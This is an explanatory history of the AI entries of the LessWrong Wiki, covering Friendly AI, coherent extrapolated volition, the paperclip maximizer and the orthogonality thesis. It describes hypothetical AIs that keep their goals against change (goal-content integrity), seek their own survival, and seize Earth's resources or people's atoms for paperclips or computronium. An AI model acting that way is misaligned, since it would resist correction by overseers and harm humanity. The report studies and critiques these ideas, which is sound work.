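# The AI entries of the old LessWrong Wiki, 2009 to 2015

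## How the wiki was founded and written, 2009 to 2015

The LessWrong Wiki was a reference site attached to LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning well that also attracted people worried about advanced artificial intelligence. It ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, from 2009 until LessWrong replaced it in 2020, and anyone with an account could edit it. Most entries explained one concept. Dozens were about AI, including Friendly AI, coherent extrapolated volition, the paperclip maximizer, the orthogonality thesis and the AI box. They defined these terms before AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, was an established field. A read-only copy of the wiki survives.

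LessWrong opened in February 2009. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, Eliezer Yudkowsky started it with his posts from Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had begun in 2006. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The nonprofit was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute, his employer, called him "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement" in its blurb for Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

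New readers who had not followed Overcoming Bias had a hard time because regulars used jargon without explaining it. Paul Crowley, who posted as ciphergoth, illustrated this with a parody sentence in which somebody "one-boxes", has a "cached thought" and defects on the "True Prisoner's Dilemma". To one-box is to take only the sealed box in Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about a being who predicts your choice almost perfectly and fills the boxes accordingly. A cached thought is an opinion that someone repeats from memory without reconsidering it.

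### Four ideas the AI entries assume

The AI entries had their own vocabulary, including "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means an AI that can reason and act across many domains, as humans can. A program that can only play chess is not an AGI, even if it plays very well.

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. An agent with a utility function $U$ picks the action $a$ with the highest expected score,

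$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

which means that it multiplies the score of each possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. Suppose an AI scores outcomes by how many stamps it owns. A certain ten stamps is worth 10 to it. A coin flip for thirty stamps or none is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so it takes the flip. Anything that has no effect on the stamp count, directly or indirectly, has no weight in the decision at all.

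The stamps here are a terminal value, something the agent wants for its own sake. The agent would value money only as a means of buying them.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised process in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, each improvement making it better at the next, until it far exceeds human ability. People disputed the idea from the start. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and around the same time the writer Kevin Kelly objected that research cannot go faster than the slow physical processes it depends on, such as the metabolism of cells. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* summarises a reply by the institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, who argued that a smarter mind would have better insight and could run far more experiments in parallel. This weakens Kelly's objection but does not remove it, because some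 experiments cannot be sped up.

These ideas lead to the worry behind most of the AI entries, that if an intelligence explosion happened, a great deal would depend on the resulting AI's utility function. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* lists, among the field's open problems, how to keep that function stable while the AI's whole picture of the world changes.

### From TiddlyWiki to wiki.lesswrong.com

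A reader with the username badger made the first attempt at a wiki. On 6 April 2009, *Rationalist Wiki* (badger, 2009) announced a small site built on TiddlyWiki, a lightweight program that stores a whole wiki in one file. Anybody could save changes using a shared password, "omega" (LessWrong's name for the predictor in Newcomb's paradox). badger meant the site as a beginner's guide and said from the start that the software would not do in the long run. The site did not last the month. TiddlyWiki kept backups of the whole file but no record of changes to each entry, so a reader who had just expanded one found no way to see the earlier version.

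Crowley set up a replacement on Wikia, a company that hosted MediaWiki sites. His announcement, *Rationalist wiki, redux* (Crowley, 2009), says he wanted a store of definitions and links that would outlast the flow of blog posts. His follow-up, *What isn't the wiki for?* (2009), counts over 20 articles and five authors in less than 15 hours. Wikia used one set of usernames for all its wikis, so some LessWrong regulars found their names taken. Crowley could do nothing about it and concluded that LessWrong should host the wiki itself as soon as possible.

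On 22 April, Yudkowsky (2009) explained in *Proposal: Use the Wiki for Concepts* what he thought the wiki was for and mentioned that the move was in progress. A short announcement, *wiki.lesswrong.com is live* (2009), then reported that the contents of the Wikia site had been transferred. The final version of the LessWrong Wiki's preserved front page counts 564 articles "since April 2009". If that phrase refers to the new site, the move took place in the last days of April.

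Rice's timeline gives a different founding date, 12 March 2009, taken from the front page's revision history, the dated list of changes that MediaWiki keeps for every page. That date cannot be right, because on 6 April badger still wrote of a wiki as something people had suggested, and Crowley's site came after that, so this report uses April. The March date may have arrived with the import. MediaWiki can carry old revisions from one site to another with their original dates, and Wikia may have supplied new wikis with ready-made pages older than the wikis themselves.

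### The quarrel over what an entry should be

Yudkowsky wanted each entry to be a summary or definition of at most a screenful, followed by links to blog posts with a sentence or two on why each was relevant. He wanted original writing to go on the blog, where readers could vote on it and argue with it. Posts would link to entries whenever they used a concept, and entries would link back to posts, so that a curious reader would keep moving between the two. He took the idea from TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices whose visitors tend to keep opening pages. When a volunteer called PeerInfinity offered to generate a wiki page for every blog post, Yudkowsky declined, answering that pages were for concepts and that the extra layer would make people "spend more time on the Wiki and less time on the blog."

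Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, wanted the wiki instead to absorb the content of the posts over time and become an "authoritative reference". Each article would be built in layers: a few sentences, then a couple of paragraphs, then the full treatment, with each layer complete in itself. The commenter thomblake gave the best reason for this. Once people have replied to a post, its author cannot rewrite it without making nonsense of the replies, whereas a wiki article can improve indefinitely. Steve Rayhawk added that anyone who wanted to explain a concept slightly better would have to write a new post that mostly repeated the old one, and so would not bother.

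Yudkowsky's side had a partial answer. If a post links to a wiki entry instead of only to older posts, its readers can find newer links as editors add them to the entry. This keeps the reading list current but doesn't fix a flawed argument.

Crowley's position was narrower than either. He wanted a glossary for newcomers, with nothing in it that could go in Wikipedia instead. His model was the entry on Newcomb's paradox, which pointed to Wikipedia for the substance and kept only LessWrong's own terms and links. A biography of Yudkowsky, for example, was a page he thought should exist only on Wikipedia. Anna Salamon asked for a list of open problems so that authors could see the gaps. Crowley thought that good articles rarely come from lists of wanted articles. Salamon asked whether he was speaking as one contributor or as the site's administrator. They argued a little, and he stood back to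 see what people would build.

Most of the later AI entries have Yudkowsky's layout, with a definition at the top followed by links to the posts. Editors also turned his division of labour into a rule on the front page. A concept qualified for an entry only after one promoted post had discussed it and another post had referred back to it, and newer ideas belonged on the blog. Editors followed Crowley's rule against duplication least, and by the end of 2012 the wiki had its own pages on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nesov's idea was partly revived that same year, when the Singularity Institute paid attention to the wiki and many entries grew into longer summaries.

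Because the wiki's format was to define a term on the page and link to the reasons elsewhere, an AI entry could state a claim fairly and still give a reader little help in deciding whether the claim was true.

### Who wrote the AI entries

AI seems to have been off limits on LessWrong in its first weeks, though the evidence is thin. Rice's timeline lists a "topic-ban" on matters to do with the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI at the start of the site, but only as an item still to be written up. In the discussion under badger's post, Yudkowsky mentioned that he had once tried to build a wiki "on a certain subject that may not be named", and that it had petered out. The joke makes sense if readers knew that AI was the forbidden subject. So the ban was probably real, but neither source gives its wording or end date. A ban would fit with the April 2009 posts on the wiki's purpose, where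 the founders' examples are Newcomb's paradox and cognitive biases and nobody proposes a set of entries on AI.

Three years later, in May 2012, *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, by the institute's executive director, Muehlhauser (2012), proposed a separate site modelled on Scholarpedia, an encyclopedia whose articles come from selected experts. Muehlhauser listed more than a hundred example articles, from AGI to the paperclip maximizer. He said most would contain research that had not been published in any form and was still in the heads and private documents of people such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He estimated $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, and $30,000 for design and hosting, a total of $462,000 over two years.

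Muehlhauser mainly argued that no single paper could serve every sceptic. One reader might doubt that AI will arrive soon, another might expect it soon but think engineers could simply lock it in a box, and a third might see no reason to prefer human values to a machine's. On a wiki, each could go straight to the page on their objection. Commenters were less sure that the wiki would survive. One pointed out that most wikis are abandoned after an initial burst of effort, and a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, reported that its private wiki had not done well. Muehlhauser replied that he had no hope of doing the job with volunteers alone.

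Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor known for work on decision theory, suggested improving the existing wiki instead. Muehlhauser replied that this was already in his queue for the remote researchers. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that three people were adding the missing pages from his list to the LessWrong wiki.

On 7 November 2012, the project's manager announced in *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) that the institute had "massively improved" the wiki, and thanked eleven people: Alex Altair, Stuart Armstrong, Adam Bales, Caleb Bell, Pedro Chaves, Joshua Fox, Steven Kaas, João Lourenço, Patrick Rhodes, Costanza Riccioli and Daniel Trenor. The manager had put content ahead of presentation and left grammar and style for readers to fix. One reader asked whether anyone was checking that these edits didn't make the pages less accurate. The Singularity Institute's December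 newsletter reported over 120 updated pages and listed a selection, including Friendly AI, coherent extrapolated volition, the orthogonality thesis, the paperclip maximizer, terminal value and intelligence explosion. The AI box isn't in that selection, but its page may still have been updated.

The institute organised the expansion and very likely paid for part of it. Muehlhauser assigned the work to remote researchers, whom the institute paid, and the progress review *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) says that nearly a dozen had been hired since August 2011. Altair, first on the list of thanks, joined the research staff that year; the Singularity Institute's *September 2012 Newsletter* congratulates him and Kaj Sotala on their new positions. The institute also ran the parent site, and told donors in its *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* that salaried staff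 wrote much of LessWrong's core content. But MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* does not list the wiki among the year's accomplishments, and none of these documents links a payment to a particular entry or shows which of the eleven were paid for their work.

The institute raised money to work on AI risk, and its staff and contractors wrote or rewrote a good share of the pages explaining why AI is a risk, which affects how far a reader should trust the entries as a neutral reference. Muehlhauser said openly that he did not assume the scholarly version would endorse all of the institute's positions, but was "pretty sure" it would recommend considerable concern. A commenter on his proposal thought the institute would want the last word on any text that made its case, and that the LessWrong community might not like its wiki being used that way. This doesn't make the entries wrong, but an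 entry's agreement with the institute is weak evidence for a claim, since both had the same source.

Volunteers kept adding entries afterwards. When a commenter posted a wish list of missing entries under the November announcement, the user AlexMennen wrote seven of them, including the doomsday argument and the delusion box, and D_Malik wrote another. One administrator estimated that clearing spam and freeing legitimate users caught by the automatic blocks took 5 to 15 minutes every day. Years later, a reader returned to the proposal for a separate scholarly wiki to ask why nobody had built it.

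### Dating an entry

The preserved copy shows each entry in its final state, including any edits made after 2015, so a sentence quoted from it as LessWrong's view in 2009 or 2014 may have been added much later. A claim about a given year therefore needs the revision history. The last revision saved before a date contains the full entry as it stood then. A sentence dates from the first revision that contains it, which may be later than the page's creation.

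The page histories can mislead, as the March 2009 date on the front page does. Text that Crowley carried over from badger's TiddlyWiki has no earlier history, because that program kept none for single entries. Usernames can also mislead. The name "badger" was taken on Wikia, so badger registered there as BJR, and users of the Wikia site had to create new accounts after the move to wiki.lesswrong.com.

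Dated documents from outside the wiki are a useful check. The November 2012 announcement does not distinguish entries the project created from those it greatly expanded, so it cannot show that an entry was new that year. But if an entry suddenly grew longer between May and November 2012, the institute was probably responsible. Talk pages, such as the one for Friendly AI, are the place to look for the reasons behind a change, because editors argued there about an entry's wording.

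## What the wiki said a good AI would be: Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

In the autumn of 2009 the wiki's entry defined a Friendly AI as an AGI whose effect on humanity is "positive rather than negative". Editors soon began to criticize the entry, and their arguments survive on LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence* (2009). In January 2013, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* used almost the same phrase.

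### Two entries, a capital letter and a coin

On 30 October 2009 Zack M. Davis proposed merging the entries on Friendly and Unfriendly AI. Davis argued that each concept is the negation of the other, and that it is hard to explain the good kind without explaining what is wrong with the bad kind. A contributor called Wedrifid agreed, but Nesov did not, and restored the Unfriendly entry the next day. He thought one page should explain what it takes to make an AI Friendly, and the other why an arbitrary AI is dangerous. The entries stayed separate, although by 2014 the Friendly AI entry had a long passage on the danger of arbitrary AIs, which is roughly what Davis had wanted.

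Davis also wanted everyone to write "unFriendly", with a capital F, because Friendliness was a technical term. Nesov thought the spelling wasn't worth caring about. Wedrifid replied that confusing the two senses was the kind of error that could lead to human extinction, and mentioned "molecular smiley face disasters". The phrase refers to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that programmers train to make people smile, and that covers the solar system with microscopic smiling faces. That AI has no ill will toward anyone, so the everyday sense of "unfriendly" describes it badly. Davis eventually asked Yudkowsky at a meetup. Yudkowsky favoured the capital but left the final decision to Michael Vassar, then the Singularity Institute's president.

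The most philosophical argument was about luck. An editor called Anonym objected that under the 2009 definition, an AI that happened to help people would count as Friendly even if things could easily have gone the other way. Anonym wanted the definition to require that the benefits follow from the design with very high probability. Davis agreed and changed the sentence. Nesov changed it back, commenting that the impossibility of reaching a good result by luck was "a conclusion down the road, not definition".

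In May 2010 Anonym returned with the example of an AI that begins by flipping a fair coin. On heads it destroys humanity, and on tails it solves an open mathematical conjecture. Either way it then destroys itself.

If the outcome decides, the verdict depends on the coin. After tails, humanity has gained a theorem and lost nothing, so the machine was a Friendly AI. After heads it was not, and nobody is left to say so. If the design decides, the verdict is the same whichever way the coin lands, because the same machine flipped it. Suppose we score the theorem at 1 and the loss of humanity at −1,000,000. The expected score before the flip is

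$$0.5\times(-1{,}000{,}000)+0.5\times 1=-499{,}999.5,$$

and no sane person would switch the thing on.

Nesov accepted this verdict. He wrote that one judges a system by what one expects from it, and before the flip this one is bad on balance. He added that it would fail even on tails, because proving one conjecture is nowhere near the best thing an AI could do with the world by human values. Anonym answered that this had been the original complaint, since a definition that mentions only the effect is wrong if expectation is what counts. Nesov then conceded that "positive effect" was a simplification and invited a better wording, provided it didn't make the point harder to get across. Anonym conceded only that the effect is part of what matters. The exchange ends there. Anonym clearly had the stronger argument about the definition, since the sentence Nesov had restored did not mention expectation,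 which was Nesov's own test.

### The entry by 2014

Editors later tried giving the term two meanings, but dropped this too. In the general sense a Friendly AI was any AGI with a positive effect, and in the narrow sense it was one of the designs that Yudkowsky thought were the only ones likely to have such an effect. The version in LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence* was last substantially updated in 2014, according to LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. It defines a Friendly AI as a superintelligence, "a really powerful optimization process", that produces good outcomes rather than harmful ones. It uses the capital F to mean that the AI promotes humane values, though the AI need not be personable, fun to be around, or even sentient.

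The new wording requires a more powerful AI but does little to exclude one that does good by luck. A superintelligent AI that acted on coin flips and happened to produce a good outcome would still fit the definition. The entry also describes an Unfriendly AI as one that "optimizes for extremely harmful outcomes", but in the next sentence it explains that such an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, which is the version the argument depends on.

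That argument rests on Yudkowsky's Five Theses, a list he published in 2013:

- An AI that can improve itself may go through an intelligence explosion.
- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
- Agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival.
- Human values are complex and have no short description.
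- They are also fragile, so that an AI with most of them right and one missing could still produce a future we would find worthless.

Together, the theses suggest that a self-improving AGI could quickly become a superintelligence, that its goals would probably have nothing to do with ours, and that it would have reasons to take what we need to survive. The editors concluded that the "vast majority" of possible superintelligences would be Unfriendly.

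The 2014 entry allowed for AGIs that are neither Friendly nor Unfriendly. An older sentence had classed every AGI that wasn't Friendly as Unfriendly, which made little sense for weak or harmless ones. In the 2014 entry, an AGI of roughly human ability is neither, because it is not a superintelligence. The same is true of a hypothetical safe "Oracle", which might not push the world strongly in any direction, or might do good or harm depending on how its operators used it. An AI that is dangerous now but will eventually rewrite itself into a Friendly one is called a "Proto-Friendly AI".

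At one point an editor added several doubts to this passage. The editor wrote that most superintelligences would endanger humanity, assuming their values did not become Friendly during self-improvement, and that some failures might be dull and harmless instead of deadly. The editor also warned against confusing what is conceptually possible with what is likely. A later revision on LessWrong removed all of these changes. Editors afterwards widened the warning by adding that some people think even human-level AGIs could be seriously dangerous, and that qualification has survived.

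The warning about likelihood deserved an answer rather than deletion. Even if most possible superintelligences are Unfriendly, engineers try to build one they want rather than picking one at random. The entry's best reply comes in its next paragraph, where the editors claim that most approaches to AGI offer no way to install a precise goal, so good intentions would not help much. That claim is about engineering methods, so counting possible minds cannot support it.

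The editors thought that programming humane values in directly would probably be impossible, because the values are complex, simple-sounding moral words hide much of that complexity, and nobody can point to where in the physical world the values are written down. A Friendly AI would therefore need some technique for generating them automatically. Developers of today's language models do this in a sense. They train a network to predict text and then adjust it with ratings of its answers by people or by other models, often guided by a written set of principles. This avoids writing the values out as code, but the ratings reward what raters approve of, which can differ from what is good for them.

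The entry also lists, without explanations, problems that somebody must solve to build a Friendly AI but could probably skip when building a superintelligence with arbitrary goals.

In Pascal's mugging, a problem about tiny probabilities, a stranger threatens to harm $10^{30}$ people unless you hand over five dollars. If you give the threat one chance in $10^{20}$ of being real, the expected number of victims is still $10^{10}$, so an agent that multiplies probability by harm will pay, and anyone can manipulate it with a large enough lie. The list pairs this with "Pascal's muggle", an agent that refuses to pay because it sets such odds so low that no evidence could change its mind.

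Löb's theorem is a result in logic. If a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This poses a difficulty for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will act well, because it would have to rely on proofs that the new version makes with the same logic.

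Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should form beliefs about a world that contains it. Standard mathematical models of an ideal learner put the learner outside the world it observes, so it cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil could destroy its hardware.

### From a box with a diamond to a utility function

These problems leave open which values the AI should end up with. Yudkowsky's proposal was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The old wiki entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, briefly summarizes his essay on it. Nearly all of the entry's text seems to predate 2016, though LessWrong's revision list shows that a cross-reference to Roko's basilisk, a notorious argument about an AI that blackmails people from the future, was added in March of that year.

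*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. You want the diamond and choose box A because you guess it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, box A was your decision and box B was your volition.

Fred wants the diamond and asks you for box A, but you know the diamond isn't in it. Handing him A would follow his instruction without helping him, so you ask what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This is the simplest form of extrapolation, and most people do it without noticing.

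For humanity, the imagined changes go much further. The AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to "the people we wished we were", and had matured in one another's company. The diamond case illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster covers plans that we would replace with better ones after another week's thought. The clause about the people we wished we were applies to a case in which Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people change their minds by talking to each other, which an extrapolation of each person in isolation would miss.

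According to the entry, the AI repeats this prediction for humanity as a whole and picks out the desires that converge. This procedure, called the "initial dynamic", produces the AI's utility function.

The word "converge" covers two separate questions. Yudkowsky asked whether extrapolating one person's wishes has a predictable result, and called the unpredictability "spread". He also asked whether different people's extrapolated wishes agree, and called this coherence. Coherence depended on how strong and consistent preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a weak, self-contradictory preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, consistent preference of 10%. The utility function is also the entry's interpretation. In the essay, the initial dynamic is meant to work out what code humanity would want to run, which might not be any kind of Friendly AI.

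### The essay that was obsolete in two days

The LessWrong Wiki entry wrongly says that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. He wrote in the essay itself, "This essay is already obsolete!", and added that it had taken only two days, but he was referring to the essay rather than to CEV. He noted at the start that the text still wasn't far from the mark, and in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* he still treated CEV as the ideal goal for a very advanced AI, though not for a first one. The entry's mistake is understandable, because he also remarked that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

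The entry goes on to describe the mistake he had found, which was confusing CEV as an initial dynamic with CEV as a "Nice Place to Live". As an initial dynamic, CEV is a way of asking people what should happen next, and it can replace itself with whatever they answer. As a Nice Place to Live, it is the arrangement people live under, with humanity's extrapolated wishes in charge of the world. Yudkowsky meant even this arrangement to be temporary, to give humanity time to grow up.

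Someone designing a pleasant world might give it a few background laws, simple enough for everyone to learn. Yudkowsky wanted to keep such laws out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses and some would be hard to remove. He gave the example of a rule that every change needs a compromise, which could itself be abolished only through a compromise. He applied the same reasoning to the suggestion that each person should get their own extrapolated wish. A collective procedure could hand power to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to redesign the whole system if the programmers had got it wrong.

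### The two problems the entry admits

The entry lists difficulty as the first problem and quotes Yudkowsky's phrase "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The quotation is misleading because he was describing an attempt to write an ordinary program with ordinary programming skills, whereas he proposed teaching a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolating. He did think the job might be too hard, and a fairer quotation would have been his statement that some of the problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined.

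In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Oscar Cunningham asked how an AI could safely scan everybody's brain when it would be unsafe until it had learned what those brains contained. One commenter suggested that it could start from the Web, conversation and the psychology literature. Mitchell Porter said that the main task was to understand how human decision-making works in general, which would not require scanning everyone. Cunningham still didn't trust an AI without human values to interview people. His concern was reasonable, because gathering information is itself an action, and a powerful AI could do it harmfully.

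The second problem is that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky anticipated this. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverged, the AI was to leave the matter open, and it would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the whole extrapolation was too chaotic, it was to stop and call a programmer. He accepted that enough divergence would make CEV unworkable as a solution. Non-convergence was therefore supposed to produce an AI that does little, which would be disappointing but not disastrous. This is less reassuring than it looks, because two days later he moved some rules out of the initial dynamic, including those that tie the AI's influence to the amount of agreement.

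Bill Hibbard's *SIAI CV critique* describes the proposal as computing a "final" collective volition in advance and, if it converges, giving it to a superintelligence as its values. Hibbard preferred a superintelligence that keeps interacting with people. His description of the proposal is partly a misreading, since the initial dynamic was meant to be replaceable, but the first extrapolation would still have to produce an answer before anyone could replace the dynamic.

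Alexander Kruel's *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a more basic objection, that there is nothing a person "really" wants. A forager who values hunting above all else might have become a vegetarian mathematician with a different upbringing. Either set of values would be his under the right circumstances, and teaching him more would not reveal which is the true one. Kruel added that nobody wants to watch a film they already know, so an all-knowing version of you would have lost many of your desires.

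One commenter answered the film example by pointing out that the extrapolated you is asked what the present you should get, not what it wants for itself, and that people happily recommend films they have no wish to see again. The forager example is harder to answer. Another commenter replied that values which depend on circumstances are still facts, only more complicated ones, and that the AI should look for the principles by which the forager would choose among them. But those principles might depend on his education too. If teaching him mathematics before ethics leads to one person and the reverse order to another, Yudkowsky's method counts the difference as spread and does not resolve it. Nobody in the discussion could say how much the AI would have left to act on.

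Vladimir Slepnev, another critic on the LessWrong Wiki reading list, questioned the idea that CEV would produce much the same result whether it started from Archimedes or from a modern American. That idea seems to assume that values have progressed since antiquity, when they may only have drifted. One reply was that both could lead to the same result simply because both are human, and that Archimedes might even have started closer to it. That is possible, but the reply assumes that a common result exists, which Kruel denied.

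### When everyone agrees on the wrong thing

The problem in Wei Dai's story would arise even if CEV were feasible and people's wishes converged. It is 2045, and the Singularity Institute is a week from running CEV. Dr. Evil can scan brains and upload them to computers, but he has storage for only a few hundred uploads. He makes a trillion copies of himself, gives each one a small unique experience so that it counts as a separate person, and compresses them to fit, which is possible because they are nearly identical. If CEV weights everyone equally, the rest of humanity now has less than 1% of the total weight.

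Scott Alexander suggested that the AI could commit itself to destroying the copies of anyone who tried this, which would deter them and so raise total utility. Wei Dai asked whose utility, given that Dr. Evil held 99% of the weight, and Alexander withdrew the idea. Another commenter proposed counting each further copy at a tenth of the one before, so that Dr. Evil's total could never exceed

$$1+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\cdots=\frac{10}{9}$$

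of one person. But this needs a test for when two people are similar enough to share a vote, and a loose test would also shrink the weight of ordinary majorities who happen to agree. Extrapolating all possible humans instead of the living ones requires a definition of "human", and whoever writes the definition can tilt the result. Porter objected that the extrapolation itself, and not the programmers, should determine how to combine people's wishes. It still needs some people to start from.

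Alex Mennen concluded that a programmer should build the AI around the programmer's own values. Mennen argued that anyone tempted by CEV cares about other people, so the results would be nearly the same, but without the loophole. Roko, another commenter, doubted that the results would be so similar, since nobody knows how far two people's values would diverge once extrapolated.

Yudkowsky considered another form of the weighting problem, in which 80% of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and vote to strip the other 20% of any say. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out in the code, arguing that programmers who fix the answer beforehand have taken over the world themselves. He would allow a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and can approve or veto it but not change it.

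## What the wiki said could go wrong: paperclips, orthogonality and the AI box

Programmers building CEV would be trying to give an AI humane values. In the wiki's most famous example, competent makers who mean no harm instead give an AI a goal that seems too trivial to worry about. The wiki's editors traced the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in the entry *Paperclip maximizer*, which LessWrong editors later renamed "Squiggle Maximizer".

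### From a harmless goal to the end of humanity

The argument starts with an AGI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips in its collection. The editors chose paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, don't stir strong feelings. With roughly human intelligence, the AGI might pursue its goal in unalarming ways, by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or starting to make them.

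The AGI would also try to improve its own intelligence, because a smarter version would get more paperclips, not because it values intelligence for its own sake. According to the entry, repeated improvements would lead to an intelligence explosion, after which the AGI might turn the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

One might expect something so clever to notice that paperclips are pointless and choose a better goal. But it has to make that choice using the goal it has now. Suppose it expects to make $10^{20}$ paperclips if it keeps its goal, and $10^6$ if it rewrites itself to value human happiness. Its current utility function $U$ counts only paperclips, so

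$$U(\text{keep})=10^{20}>U(\text{change})=10^{6},$$

and all the happiness that would follow from the change counts for nothing.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) called this tendency "goal-content integrity" and gave several exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others. Possible partners who can inspect its goals will refuse to deal with a machine that would break any promise for one more paperclip, so the machine may benefit from starting to value promises for their own sake. An agent might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and hardly ever affects a decision. The wiki's statement that the AGI "won't revise or otherwise change its goals" is therefore too strong. The exceptions are not very reassuring, though, since a paperclip maximizer would only have reason to become trustworthy to people who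 had something it needed.

The AGI doesn't hate people, but they are in its way because they use resources it could turn into paperclips. They are also, in the line from Yudkowsky at the top of the entry, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

The editors added that all this could happen without an intelligence explosion. If society already ran largely on automated systems, the first borderline AGI might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick. They didn't say what the trick would be.

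### What the story assumes

The thought experiment shows that such an agent is conceivable. The story is consistent, and the makers' good intentions do not prevent the ending. The case for expecting an AGI to behave this way depends on the editors' remark, late in the description, that an AGI is simply "a utility-function-maximizer".

That is an assumption about how people will build AGI. A human stamp collector also wants to eat and stay out of prison, and nobody can write down the function that balances these wishes. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong pointed out that many possible AI designs, including neural networks, don't have a utility function either. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and any goals they have come from training. Training might still produce something that acts like a maximizer, but that needs a separate argument, which the entry doesn't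 contain.

The entry concludes that an AGI not specifically programmed to be benevolent would be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one, and that any AGI must have human values as its terminal value if it is not to destroy us. One imaginary machine can't establish this about every AGI. These conclusions also conflict with the wiki's Friendly AI entry, which by 2014 made an exception for AGIs of roughly human ability.

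### Cancer, smiles and the Riemann hypothesis

The editors also listed goals that sound good but could end just as badly if an AI satisfied them as completely as possible. An AI whose only goal is to eliminate cancer could achieve it by vaporizing everyone. They included Yudkowsky's example of an AI meant to make people smile, which could succeed by rearranging their faces.

The mathematical variant is more interesting because its goal has an end point. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An AI with the sole goal of settling it might convert all available matter into "computronium", the most efficient possible computing material. It seems that such an AI should finish the job and stop. But suppose it scores a correct proof at 1 and anything else at 0. Its expected score is then just the probability $p$ that it ends up with a correct proof:

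$$EU=p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p.$$

More computers raise $p$ both before the AI has a proof, by making it more likely to find one, and afterwards, by letting it check again for errors. If covering another continent in computers raises $p$ from 0.9990 to 0.9991, the AI does so, because it places no value on anything that would be lost. If it gave even a modest weight to the people living there, their loss would outweigh the gain. A finite goal is therefore not enough to prevent disaster, which happens because the AI has no other goals.

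Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This doesn't test the wiki's example of an AI that takes no guidance and whose only goal is to prove the hypothesis, since Alpöge guided the search, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

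### Any goal, or more or less any goal

A paperclip maximizer has to be very good at achieving its goals and indifferent to what people value. The LessWrong Wiki's *Orthogonality thesis*, an entry on one of Yudkowsky's Five Theses, addresses whether such a mind is possible. It defines the thesis as the claim that an AI can have "any combination of intelligence level and goal".

Bostrom, who named the thesis, wrote more cautiously that "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the word doesn't imply wisdom. He thought people underrate how strange an artificial mind could be because they have only met human ones. He gave the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but whose brains were nearly identical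 compared with the range of possible minds.

The qualifier "more or less" is needed because Armstrong admitted that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Under "Pathological Cases", the wiki's editors listed two exceptions, an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. The second might be intelligent for a while, but it would use that intelligence to make itself unintelligent. Armstrong also excluded goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up every time. Bostrom added that a very simple system may not have the memory for a complex goal. None of these exceptions rules out a superintelligence that wants paperclips, because that goal is easy to describe and doesn't concern the AI's own intelligence.

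### Who has to prove what

The editors called the thesis the default position and put the burden of proof on anyone who would limit the range of possible AIs. Their main support was a list from Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was one of the eleven people thanked for the 2012 expansion of the wiki. Armstrong's list gives seven things that a denier must believe about some goal $G$:

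- No efficient algorithm with that goal can exist in the real world.
- A being with the same goal and unlimited resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years to try.
- A well-resourced human society could not achieve $G$ itself, however motivated.
- The same goes for any alien society.
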